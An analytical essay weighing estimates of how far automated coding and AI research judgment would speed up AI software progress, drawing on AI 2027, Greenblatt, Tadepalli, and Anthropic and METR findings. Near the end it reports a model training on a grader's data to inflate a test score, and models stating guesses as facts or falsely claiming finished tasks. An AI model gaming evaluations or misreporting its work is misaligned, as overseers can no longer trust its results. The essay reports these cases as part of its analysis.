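Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried to estimate the effect indirectly, by asking how much researchers would slow down with a thirtieth of the compute and then multiplying their remaining speed by 30. The reasoning is that if everyone in a lab worked 30 times as fast on the same chips, each hour of their work would come with a thirtieth of the compute. This is a better question than the one about SlowCorp, because it makes compute scarce relative to labor, as automation would. A large cut in compute is also easier to imagine than 900 times the labor.

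In two informal polls, people estimated how much faster they would progress with 10 times the compute. On Twitter, 185 people answered, and the median was toward the high end of the range from 1.2 to 2 times. A Slack poll of AI safety researchers produced six answers from five people, because one gave separate figures for theoretical and empirical research. The median in that poll was 1.18 times the current speed with 10 times the compute, and 0.6 times with a tenth of the compute.

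Safety researchers probably use less compute than people who train frontier models, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. They then assumed that each further tenfold cut would slow research by the same proportion:

speed with 1/30 of the compute = 0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

They give the result as 0.22, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. The formula actually gives 0.26, which would make the gain nearly 8. This error is small compared with the effect of the judgment behind the 0.4:

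| Research speed with a tenth of the compute | Where the figure comes from | Gain if staff work 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Highest Slack answer (theoretical research) | 30 times |
| 0.6 | Slack median | 14 times |
| 0.4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment | 7.8 times |
| 0.2 | Lowest Slack answer | 2.8 times |
| 0.1 | Research limited by compute alone | None |

Labs' budgets suggest that the adjustment should have been larger. If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, and that share also holds for large changes, cutting compute to a tenth would slow research to 0.21 times its current speed. Staff who worked 30 times as fast with the same compute would then make progress only about 3 times as fast. Frontier research probably depends on compute much more than the poll respondents' work does, though another possibility is that labs are overspending on chips.

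The two forecasters also disagreed about whether to raise the 7 because AI researchers can work around the clock. Lifland would have raised it to about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because the poll answers were already being extrapolated from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one.

The 7 is the first step in their estimate for AI that matches the best human researchers but is 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. They multiply it by 3 for the greater number of researchers and by 2.5 for their higher quality, then roughly halve it because copies of the same AI would share blind spots, which gives 26. When they start from the Forethought interviews instead, they multiply the doubled mean by the same 2.5 and get 24, an agreement they call surprising.

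The agreement between the two calculations is less impressive than it looks. Both use the same factor for quality, but only the one based on the polls includes the discount for shared blind spots. The Forethought scenario copied every employee, so replacing those copies with copies of the best would lose diversity there too. Applying the same discount would lower its result from 24 to about 12. Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied their own guesses about each advantage of automated researchers and got 417, but they thought this was too high and settled on 25.

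### Faster engineers without faster judgment

All these scenarios speed up research judgment along with engineering. AutomatedCorp's staff are all world-class researchers, the Forethought copies can do everything their originals could, and in the calculation from the polls everyone is 30 times as fast at every part of the job. Unlimited engineering labor alone would help much less with choosing projects, which accounts for the largest single estimate in the interviews. Even some of the gain from eliminating bugs would disappear, because the interviewees sometimes counted a misguided research question as a bug.

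The slow-company argument is especially weak when applied to engineering alone. Suppose engineering takes half of a researcher's working time and Amdahl's law holds. Making engineering 50 times slower would make the same work take about 25 times as long, but making it 50 times faster would only about double the speed of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar distinction in their forecast, which gives a 25-fold speedup for AI that does all of the research and a 5-fold speedup for a superhuman coder.

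## How much free engineering would speed up AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that software progress would be about five times as fast if coding took almost no time, but a lab had the same chips as before and people still chose its experiments. Their guess assumes a "superhuman coder", which means that the lab could use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents for each of its researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the lab's top coder. They take this to mean that coding as a whole becomes about 100 times faster, and then guess how much the slower steps in research would reduce that gain.

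The multiplier measures how much faster the lab makes software progress with AI than it would without it. A multiplier of 5 means the lab makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in five weeks without AI, with training compute held nearly constant in both cases.

### Five effects of fast code

Fast code doesn't make a training run finish sooner on the same chips, and it doesn't improve the idea behind the run. Most of the gain therefore has to come from using the chips more productively. Kokotajlo and Lifland list four ways to do that and one drawback:

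| Effect | Guessed change in the speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the best project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running richer experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

Labs divide their chips among several teams partly because no team can keep all of them busy. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a team with 20% of the chips would go only about 1.5 times as fast if it suddenly got all of them, because it would have little important work to run on them while it wrote its next piece of code. If it could write code almost instantly, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one ended and go about five times as fast.

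But the other teams would have to stop, so the lab gains only if the favored project is worth more than the ones it displaces. Suppose five teams have equal shares of the chips, and each team's speed is proportional to its compute. Moving all the compute to the best project then multiplies the lab's progress by the value of that project divided by the average value of all five. For a gain of 1.5 to 3 times, the best project must be worth 1.5 to 3 times the average, and the lab must have the research judgment to identify it. The lab might gain a little more from running projects one after another, since each could build on the last. It might also gain less, because an experiment with five times as many chips may not finish in a fifth of the time.

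The guess about smaller experiments assumes that every team would look for ways to test its ideas with less compute, and that the lab would shift toward work that needs little compute, such as very elaborate scaffolds. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that some experiments lose most of their value when a team shrinks them.

Agents could reduce wasted compute by checking every experiment for bugs before it starts, including the small ones. They could watch it run, fix some problems almost immediately, and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Even medium-sized runs now often go overnight with nobody watching. Agents could also make the code use the chips more fully. A gain of 1.2 to 2 times implies that labs now lose between a sixth and a half of their experiment compute to such problems. This is the easiest of the five guesses to test, because a lab could check it against its own records.

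If engineering were free, researchers could run richer experiments that test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations for a result. They often skip these experiments today because nobody has time to write the extra code.

The drawback is that all the agents would be copies of the same AI, so each would be likely to miss whatever the others missed. A stuck engineer can ask a colleague who thinks differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that using copies would make at most a 20% difference, since the agents could still ask people for help.

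### Multiplying the guesses

Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8

which is also Kokotajlo and Lifland's result. Their 90% interval is 3.4 to 10. One gets the same interval by assuming that each range has a 90% chance of being right and that the errors are independent. The second assumption is doubtful. All four gains depend on how well labor can make up for scarce compute, so anyone who is too optimistic about that will probably overestimate all of them. If every guess were at the bottom of its range, the product would be 1.9, and if every guess were at the top, it would be 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland do say that their real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

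Concentrating compute matters most. Without it, the other four effects multiply to about 2.8.

The product leaves out some considerations. Free engineering would help labs build more and better training environments, which make models more capable without any new scientific insight. A superhuman coder would also be somewhat skilled at choosing experiments. But the time people need to think, plan and analyze might become a limit sooner than expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5, which they call "just a guess".

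Multiplying separate estimates like this tends to give too high a result. For AI that does all of the research, the product was 417, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's final estimate was 25. In Forethought's interviews, the product was 14, but direct answers were about 5. Shrinking 5.8 by the same proportions on a logarithmic scale would give 2.6 or 2.9, which suggests that rounding it down to 5 wasn't enough. This correction is crude, and it may be too large because the effects of fast code are easier to imagine than those of a fully automated lab.

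### Greenblatt's formula

In 2025, Greenblatt used two exponents instead of a list of effects:

speed of software progress = (X^0.7)^0.6 = X^0.42

Here X is the engineering speed-up, 0.7 is the weight of engineering within research labor, and 0.6 is the weight of labor relative to compute. He chose both weights to be generous to people who expect large gains. For a superhuman coder he set X to 60, which combines a thirtyfold gain in speed with some allowance for the number of copies.

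The formula then gives 5.6, but his central guess for the engineering part alone was 3.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.31. He thought a superhuman coder would get close to 5 only because it would also help with other kinds of work. Labs' spending suggests an even lower exponent, about 0.23 if labor accounts for a third of research spending and engineering for 70% of labor.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | X = 2 | X = 4 | X = 60 | X = 1 million |
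|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Greenblatt's generous weights | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 331 |
| 0.31 | His central guess of 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 69 |
| 0.23 | Labor's share of research spending | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 25 |

The exponent estimated from spending may be too low, because spending shares measure what labs gain from adding staff, and making staff faster is probably worth more than adding them. The close match between 5.6 and the AI 2027 figure is weak support for either number, because Greenblatt used the AI 2027 figure to check whether his weights were reasonable.

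The last column shows why the formula can't be used to estimate how much literally free engineering would speed up progress. Under Cobb-Douglas, each doubling of engineering speed multiplies progress by the same factor (1.34 with Greenblatt's weights), however much engineering the lab already has. The formula doesn't account for the point at which every idea people think worth testing already has flawless code and is waiting for chips. Greenblatt recognized that the people who decide what to test would eventually limit the gain. He considered the formula reasonable only for moderate speed-ups, so using it for an X of 60 is already questionable.

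Amdahl's law has the opposite problem, since it allows no substitution within a researcher's work. If engineering takes 70% of working time, making it free multiplies labor by at most 3.3. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.6 for labor, software progress becomes at most 2.1 times as fast. If engineering takes half the time and labor's weight is one third, software progress becomes at most 1.26 times as fast. Skeptics who think free engineering would hardly matter have to believe something close to this last case.

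### Newman's objection and the replies

Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated an objection from Amdahl's law. In their example, writing and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that up at all, but AI is far better than people at choosing experiments. Progress could still more than double, because each experiment would be more valuable. Newman replies in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that this treats progress as the product of two factors, when AI research also includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing safety. Doing one of these brilliantly doesn't always make up for doing another slowly. Newman also expects AI to learn to choose experiments well only long after it learns to implement them.

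Kokotajlo and Lifland's example doesn't help much with free engineering, where coding becomes fast but people choose experiments no better than before. In that case, extra engineering can get around Amdahl's law only by making each experiment or chip more valuable. The five effects are an attempt to estimate that increase in value.

Newman illustrated the limit with 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but provides little help with the other 10, those 10 still take at least 1% of the original time, so the whole process can become at most 100 times faster. The later stages of AI 2027 exceed this limit, with speed-ups of 250 and 2,000. The same reasoning allows a fivefold speed-up as long as the activities that AI doesn't help with take less than a fifth of the time. But with a superhuman coder, people would still have to choose experiments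 and interpret results, which probably takes more than a fifth of researchers' time. So even the fivefold estimate requires automated engineering to bring benefits besides saving time.

Newman accepted one reply, in which a commenter pointed out that AI 2027's superhuman coder milestone requires an AI to be better than human research engineers at every pure engineering task, including the one hardest to automate. If one task takes years longer to automate, the milestone arrives years later, but the speed-up at the milestone is no smaller. Lifland added that an AI could still meet the definition if it was slightly worse than people at a few activities, provided that the lab could manage despite this.

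This answers the objection much better for AI that does all of the research than for a superhuman coder. The first kind of AI can do even its weakest task 30 times as fast as a person. With only a superhuman coder, people still do the tasks outside engineering at their usual speed. The same commenter granted that Newman's point about varied activities applies to the superhuman coder milestone, though it may not change the overall forecast much. Some engineering may also involve no coding. Another commenter listed failed chips, damaged cables and overheating servers, which technicians have to repair by hand.

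A different reply is Gustafson's point that people with faster tools take on different work. The formula for it is often called the Gustafson-Barsis law:

amount of work done = (1 − p) + p × s

Here p is the share of time that people spend on the faster part after the speed-up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If engineering becomes 100 times as fast and a researcher still spends half the week on it, they get 50.5 times as much work done. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.98 times for a researcher who spent half the week on engineering before the change.

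The 50.5 figure measures the amount of work rather than its value. It would be the right measure only if the hundredth test of an experiment were as useful as the first. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, each additional piece of engineering is worth less than the last, and the researcher's output rises tenfold. Even that figure doesn't account for whether the lab has enough chips to use the output. Gustafson's argument is a good reason to reject 1.98 as a firm limit, but it doesn't provide an alternative number.

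### The revised AI Futures model

The group behind AI 2027 later reduced its own estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. With Lifland's median parameters, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The most comparable version of the AI 2027 model had predicted January 2027. AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

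| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameters, mostly for how fast AI's coding ability improves | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |

Part of the first change corrects a mistake about diminishing returns. As a lab makes the easier improvements, the remaining ones take more effort, but the old model assumed that if AI doubled a lab's research speed, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the lab had that AI. Lifland gives an extreme example in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. An AI that would make today's research a million times faster would achieve very little in a lab whose algorithms were already close to the best possible.

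In the new model, the growth rate of software efficiency equals research effort divided by S^β, where S is current efficiency and β measures how quickly further gains become harder. If effort would otherwise have grown at a steady rate, a one-time doubling of effort first doubles the growth rate. The extra growth then fades, leaving software 2^(1/β) times as efficient as it would have been. Free engineering is also a one-time gain, so it would cause a burst of progress, but a lasting acceleration would need something else to keep increasing research effort.

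The rest of the first change concerns the period between 2025 and the superhuman coder. In the old model, AI halfway to that milestone provided half of the superhuman coder's speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale. The new model gives lower speed-ups for this period. AI Futures Project attributes about half of the difference to a bug in the old calculation and the other half to an overly optimistic choice of method.

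The new model is less pessimistic about how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research. Lifland puts the speedup at "15x uplift or something" on AXRP, in an episode that came out in August 2026 but was clearly recorded some months earlier. He gave the number from memory, and it is one of the model's least certain inputs. Its 90% interval runs from 2, which would satisfy most skeptics, to about 200, which would make compute almost irrelevant as a limit on coding.

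A speed-up of 15 may seem to contradict the lower estimates, but it applies to infinite coding labor. The model combines coding labor and experiment compute with a CES function whose median ρ is about −0.155. A ceiling of 15 then implies a weight of 0.66 for compute, almost the same as compute's share of research spending. With these two numbers, and leaving out the rest of the model, the gains are:

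| Coding speed-up | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 60 times | 3.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.2 times |
| 1 million times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 15 times |

A lab is unlikely to see a speed-up large enough to get even halfway to the ceiling. Making coding 60 times as fast gives a result close to Greenblatt's 3.5.

The best estimate seems to be that nearly free engineering would make software progress about 3 times faster, and anything from 2 to 5 times is easy to defend. The speedup would be below 2 only if researchers had little use for more engineering. It would be well above 5 only if the ceiling on the speedup were much higher than labs' spending on chips suggests, or if AI also had good research judgment.

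In a 2026 update from AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current engineering speed-up at AI companies is 2 times. He expects the speed-up minus 1 to double every five months, so the speed-up would reach 20 times in about 21 months. He thinks a company at that point would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code, though the full model puts this point at 32 times. With a speed-up of 20 times, the CES calculation with the two lower exponents implies that software progress would be about 2 to 2.5 times as fast. AI Futures Project has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research when AI 2027 came out, which is partly why it thinks progress has been slower than in the scenario.

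### Why labs haven't simply hired more engineers

In an online debate when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best coding models, a skeptic argued that labs had enough money to hire competent engineers until engineering no longer held them back. The skeptic added that academics and open-source developers were trying out many ideas that labs could use for free, and that the labs' chips were already busy around the clock, so faster engineers would have had no spare hardware for their experiments. The skeptic thought AI engineers might double the productivity of research labor, but not increase it tenfold.

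Greenblatt replied that labs can't hire the kind of engineer that AI might become, because nobody on the job market works ten times as fast as a normal engineer, day and night, for almost nothing. A lab can also train an AI once and run as many copies as it needs, without the difficulties of managing a large staff. He had in mind AI at least as good as a typical engineer at a frontier lab. His impression from people in the field was that engineering makes up most of research labor, and that labs want fast, capable engineers about as much as they want research scientists.

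He also estimated that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each running a quarter of the time, would have cost about $400,000 a year at public prices, similar to one employee's salary. That model wasn't good enough to do the job, but the estimate suggested that price wouldn't be the main obstacle once a model could do it.

Greenblatt is right that the hiring argument proves too little. Like spending shares, hiring shows how valuable one more engineer is at current pay, but not what a lab would do with engineering at a sixtieth of the price. A lab can have all the engineers it wants at current pay and still gain a lot from free engineering. If the price fell to a sixtieth, the lab could buy 60 times as much engineering for the same money, and using the exponent of 0.23 from labs' spending, its software progress would be 2.6 times as fast.

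The argument does make a severe shortage unlikely, because if another engineer were worth ten times their pay, labs would be recruiting even faster. But Lifland says on AXRP that Anthropic's research staff may have been tripling every year, which would be surprising if the lab already had enough people.

Labs have also started to use AI for large amounts of engineering. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median user in its research department produced 56 times as much output with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median user in its engineering department produced 27 times as much. Researchers evidently wanted a lot of engineering that they hadn't been able to get from colleagues. It is less clear how valuable this work was, because researchers don't personally pay for the agents and may use them for things that are barely worth doing.

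### Is engineering ever free?

Agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, and researchers at OpenAI now use agents heavily. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher (ranked by agent use) was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices it charges customers, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. Over a full year, that is about $220,000 and $2.6 million per person. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says OpenAI's chart shows the median close to zero in February, at about $150 a day in June, and climbing steeply from late July.

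OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. But if it could have sold the same computing to customers, the price is a fair measure of what it gives up.

The expense still looks modest for the lab as a whole. If OpenAI has 1,000 researchers who use an average of $2,000 of compute a day, they would use $730 million a year, or about 1.5% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. That average is plausible when a few people use far more than the rest, but both it and the number of researchers are guesses. The expense would be a larger share of research compute, which is only part of the $50 billion.

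The hundredfold rise in six months that OpenAI announced in July 2026 suggests that this share is growing quickly. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have been below 1% at the start, and it can grow another hundredfold only if it is still below 1%. Soon, giving agents more computing will have to leave noticeably less for experiments.

AI 2027 assumes that coding agents take only 5% of a lab's compute. If compute has a weight of two thirds, losing 5% of it slows software progress by about 3%. But a lab might give agents much more. Suppose AI does all the engineering, so that engineering requires only chips, and progress follows a Cobb-Douglas function with weights of 0.23 for engineering and 0.67 for experiment compute. The lab then progresses fastest if it divides its chips in proportion to those weights, with about 26% for agents and 74% for experiments. Having fewer chips for experiments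 would by itself slow progress by about 18%, but the additional engineering would more than make up for this.

In this case, each piece of code gets cheaper but the lab uses more of it, so engineering never becomes free. If engineering and compute are complements, as in the AI Futures model, the agents' share should eventually fall as they get more efficient, because additional code becomes nearly useless without more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of computing for AI workers could itself hold back research. They list the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labor among the biggest unknowns that labs could resolve. If labs published this split every year, outsiders could see whether the agents' share levels off at a few percent or keeps growing at the expense of experiments.

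## Research judgment when coding is cheap

The estimate that nearly free engineering would make software progress about 3 times faster assumes that people keep choosing experiments about as well as they do now. If those choices are the main limit on progress, the estimate is too high. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls this a natural objection to its own evidence: Claude can write the code and run the experiment, but people still decide which problems to work on, and that may matter most.

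### Choosing from a longer list

A lab that can't get more chips can still learn more from each experiment by choosing better ones. Choosing well matters more when code is easy to write, because there are more experiments the lab could run.

Suppose a lab has enough chips for ten experiments a week. One idea in ten is worth 10 units of progress, and the others are worth 1 unit each. When coding is slow, the staff can prepare only 12 experiments, so they run nearly all of them and it hardly matters who chooses. When coding is free, they can prepare 100. The average results are:

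| Judgment of the person choosing | Progress with 12 experiments prepared | Progress with 100 prepared | Gain from free coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 19 | 19 | None |
| Can rule out half of the weak ideas | 20.8 | 26.4 | 1.3 times |
| Can rule out 90% of the weak ideas | 20.8 | 57.4 | 2.8 times |
| Always recognizes a good idea | 20.8 | 100 | 4.8 times |

In this example, effortless coding helps only when paired with good judgment, but in a real lab it would also save compute regardless of who chooses the experiments, for instance by catching bugs before a run. Judgment would also matter less if ideas differed less in value. Still, a lab that can now code ten times as many ideas as it can run has good reason to care who chooses among them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect returns to diminish sharply without better choices, because hardware and waiting time would limit progress.

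### How much better the best researchers are

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as its best people than if everyone were at its median. Their median answer was 6.25 times, well above the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. This included a 3.25-fold difference from choosing experiments.

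If the parts multiply, all other skills together account for a factor of about 1.9, so judgment matters considerably more than engineering skill in this survey.

A real lab already has some of its best people, so it would gain less than 6.25-fold by raising everyone to their level. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it would gain half as much on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2.5. The same adjustment reduces 3.25 to 1.8. On these numbers, giving everyone the judgment of the lab's best researchers would help less than making engineering nearly free, though doing both would help more than either alone.

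The survey is weak evidence for any of these numbers. Eight friends of two forecasters are not a representative sample, and nobody has seen a company made up of only its best or only its median researchers. People may also overrate the judgment of colleagues who had good luck, the most promising projects or the most chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland's paraphrase of the question doesn't specify whether compute stays fixed. Large differences in pay do suggest that labs value some researchers far more than others, but labs also pay for engineering skill.

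Kokotajlo and Lifland go much further for AI. They think the best possible choice of experiments would be at least 1,000 times as good as the top humans' choice. They argue that returns don't seem to diminish sharply at the top of the human range, and that people are probably not close to the limits of intelligence. Neither point helps much in estimating how much more progress a perfect choice of experiments could get from a fixed number of chips.

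### When some tasks stay human

To study whether judgment is the bottleneck, economists divide research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research this way. In the model, people spend all their time on the tasks that only they can do, as long as there is enough AI labor for the automated ones.

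Because the model treats tasks as complements, even unlimited AI labor can raise research output only to

maximum output = 1 / h^(1/(1 − σ))

where output without AI is 1, h is the share of research work that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, taken from an earlier Epoch AI model of automation. With that value, the formulas give these levels of research output:

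| Share only people can do | AI labor equal to 10 times the staff | 100 times | Unlimited | Unlimited, under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 9.9 | 32 | 62 | 5 |
| 10% | 11 | 68 | 366 | 10 |

If people still have to do half of the work, more or faster AI labor soon adds little. Going from 10 to 100 times the staff raises output by little more than a quarter, and unlimited staff would add another 8%. Reducing the human-only share from 50% to 20% raises the ceiling on output tenfold. But with only 10 times the staff, reducing it further to 10% hardly helps, because the same AI labor has to cover more tasks.

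Tadepalli uses the model to ask when AI progress could keep accelerating if the numbers of chips and staff stay fixed. The share of work that only humans can do has to shrink fast enough, and each chip has to supply enough additional AI labor, to make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The supply of AI labor was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of all simulations, but Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability that it will happen.

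In Tadepalli's calibration, the work that only people can do does not usually hold AI back. This conclusion depends on how Tadepalli measures that work. The model assumes that AI can do every task that takes a human expert up to a certain amount of time, and none that takes longer. Using 96 tasks from METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of that limit automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. By METR's figures, the limit has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, although less than half of that growth comes from better software.

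A task's length is a poor measure of the judgment it requires. A senior researcher may decide after four minutes with a plot that a project is hopeless. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024, so a model based on task length would classify that decision as automated more than two years ago. If the decision instead counts as taking years, because the researcher needed experience to make it, then nobody knows how long such tasks are, and we can't use METR's suite to estimate how many of them remain.

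Tadepalli objects to older models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model avoids this for research as a whole, but it has a similar problem because it treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. It assumes that once AI can choose experiments at all, enough mediocre choices are worth as much as one excellent choice. This is a bad assumption when testing each choice takes scarce chips.

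Tadepalli also leaves experiment compute out of the model, so the outputs in the table measure research labor, not the speed of progress. If labor has a weight of one third, as labs' spending suggests, ten times the research labor would make software progress only about 2.2 times as fast.

### Is progress mostly trial and repair?

Anthropic argues that judgment may limit progress less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already very good at this. Even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, people could focus on that, which Anthropic describes as a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person could direct far more research than before.

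If direction takes 5% of the work and Claude does the rest instantly, then by Amdahl's law each person can direct 20 times as much work. If direction takes 20%, the limit is five times as much. Anthropic gives no measurement to support the single-digit figure for direction, and deciding, designing and interpreting together probably took up a good deal more of researchers' time than that before AI.

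More recent figures also suggest that people have plenty left to do. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Claude may help with much of the work that it doesn't lead. But Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining work is mostly judgment or engineering that Claude still does badly.

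A bigger problem is that 20 times as much research would also need many more experiments. Anthropic itself writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. Its argument therefore gives more reason to think labs can overcome a shortage of judgment than a shortage of chips.

The historical evidence only partly supports the view that AI progress can come from many small improvements. Most improvements may be small, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they measured to two changes. One was the Transformer. The other corrected a faulty rule, which was closer to trial and error than to sudden insight. Progress in post-training and data, which they left out, may well consist of many small steps. A lab could probably make a lot of progress through such steps over a year or two, but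 it would be risky to assume that a decade of progress won't require another advance as large as the Transformer.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the idea that human judgment already sets a hard limit, but the finding is difficult to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

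Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's findings that AI has multiplied Anthropic's research labor by 4 to 9, and perhaps by 10. If the gain were tenfold, human judgment could not be much of a bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, a gain that large requires that people have to do at most about 41% of the work themselves, or 10% under Amdahl's law. But Cotra's inference attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of it after counting the growth in Anthropic's research compute. The gain in labor would then be smaller, and people could still be doing much more of the work.

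### Claude's choice of the next step

Trial and repair takes judgment too, because someone has to decide what to try next. Anthropic tested models' judgment on real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher took a detour. Given only the work up to that point, various models proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better.

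Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researchers 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and on those the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both results hold for Mythos Preview and researchers go astray at a quarter of their decisions, the model would make the better choice about 31% of the time. It would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers went astray at more than two thirds of their decisions.

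The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative, since all the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests Claude is getting better at noticing alternatives to a bad plan. A researcher could already benefit from asking it for a second opinion, but would need enough judgment to know when to ignore the answer.

The judge's verdicts are somewhat doubtful because it was another Claude, which may favor the way Claude models reason, and because it had access to each session's outcome. Research outcomes depend partly on luck, so a judge with hindsight may reward lucky decisions over sensible ones. The decisions were also fairly small, closer to working out why a run crashed than to deciding whether an idea deserves a tenth of the lab's chips for a month.

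### Agents that designed their own experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents made larger decisions. They had to find out how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of a gap they closed:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap ran from the weak supervisor's performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

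The result is impressive, but the agents also did far more work than the researchers. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, they recovered about 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour, compared with 0.12 for the agents. The last part of the gap was presumably harder to close, and the agents cost only about $22 an hour. Still, the comparison doesn't show that the agents chose better experiments, since they may have chosen worse ones but run many more.

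That strategy works when each attempt uses little compute and gets a reliable score, but a lab can't use it for experiments that take thousands of chips for weeks. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A frontier lab needs to know which small-scale results will hold up at scale, and the agents couldn't learn that from the score in this project.

A model can also score well without doing the intended task. *Section 2*, an online summary of Mythos Preview's system card, describes a forecasting test in which the model found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the results. In ordinary research, somebody has to notice that a result is suspiciously good.

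### Weaknesses that remain

Mythos Preview had trouble verifying work, and Mythos 5 sometimes stated guesses as facts. These flaws matter more for research judgment than for coding, because a bug often makes a program crash, while a researcher who believes a false result may use the next month's compute to pursue it.

Later models have improved on some of this. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic judged that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers."

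METR reached a similar view in its investigation that autumn. According to Globaia, METR found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life."

### What the mathematical discoveries show

AI can have important new ideas despite these weaknesses. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces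 a completely new construction. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude.

To make these discoveries, AI had to find promising approaches among an enormous number of possibilities, which is a large part of what people mean by research judgment. The discoveries are therefore evidence against the view that AI will be limited to routine work.

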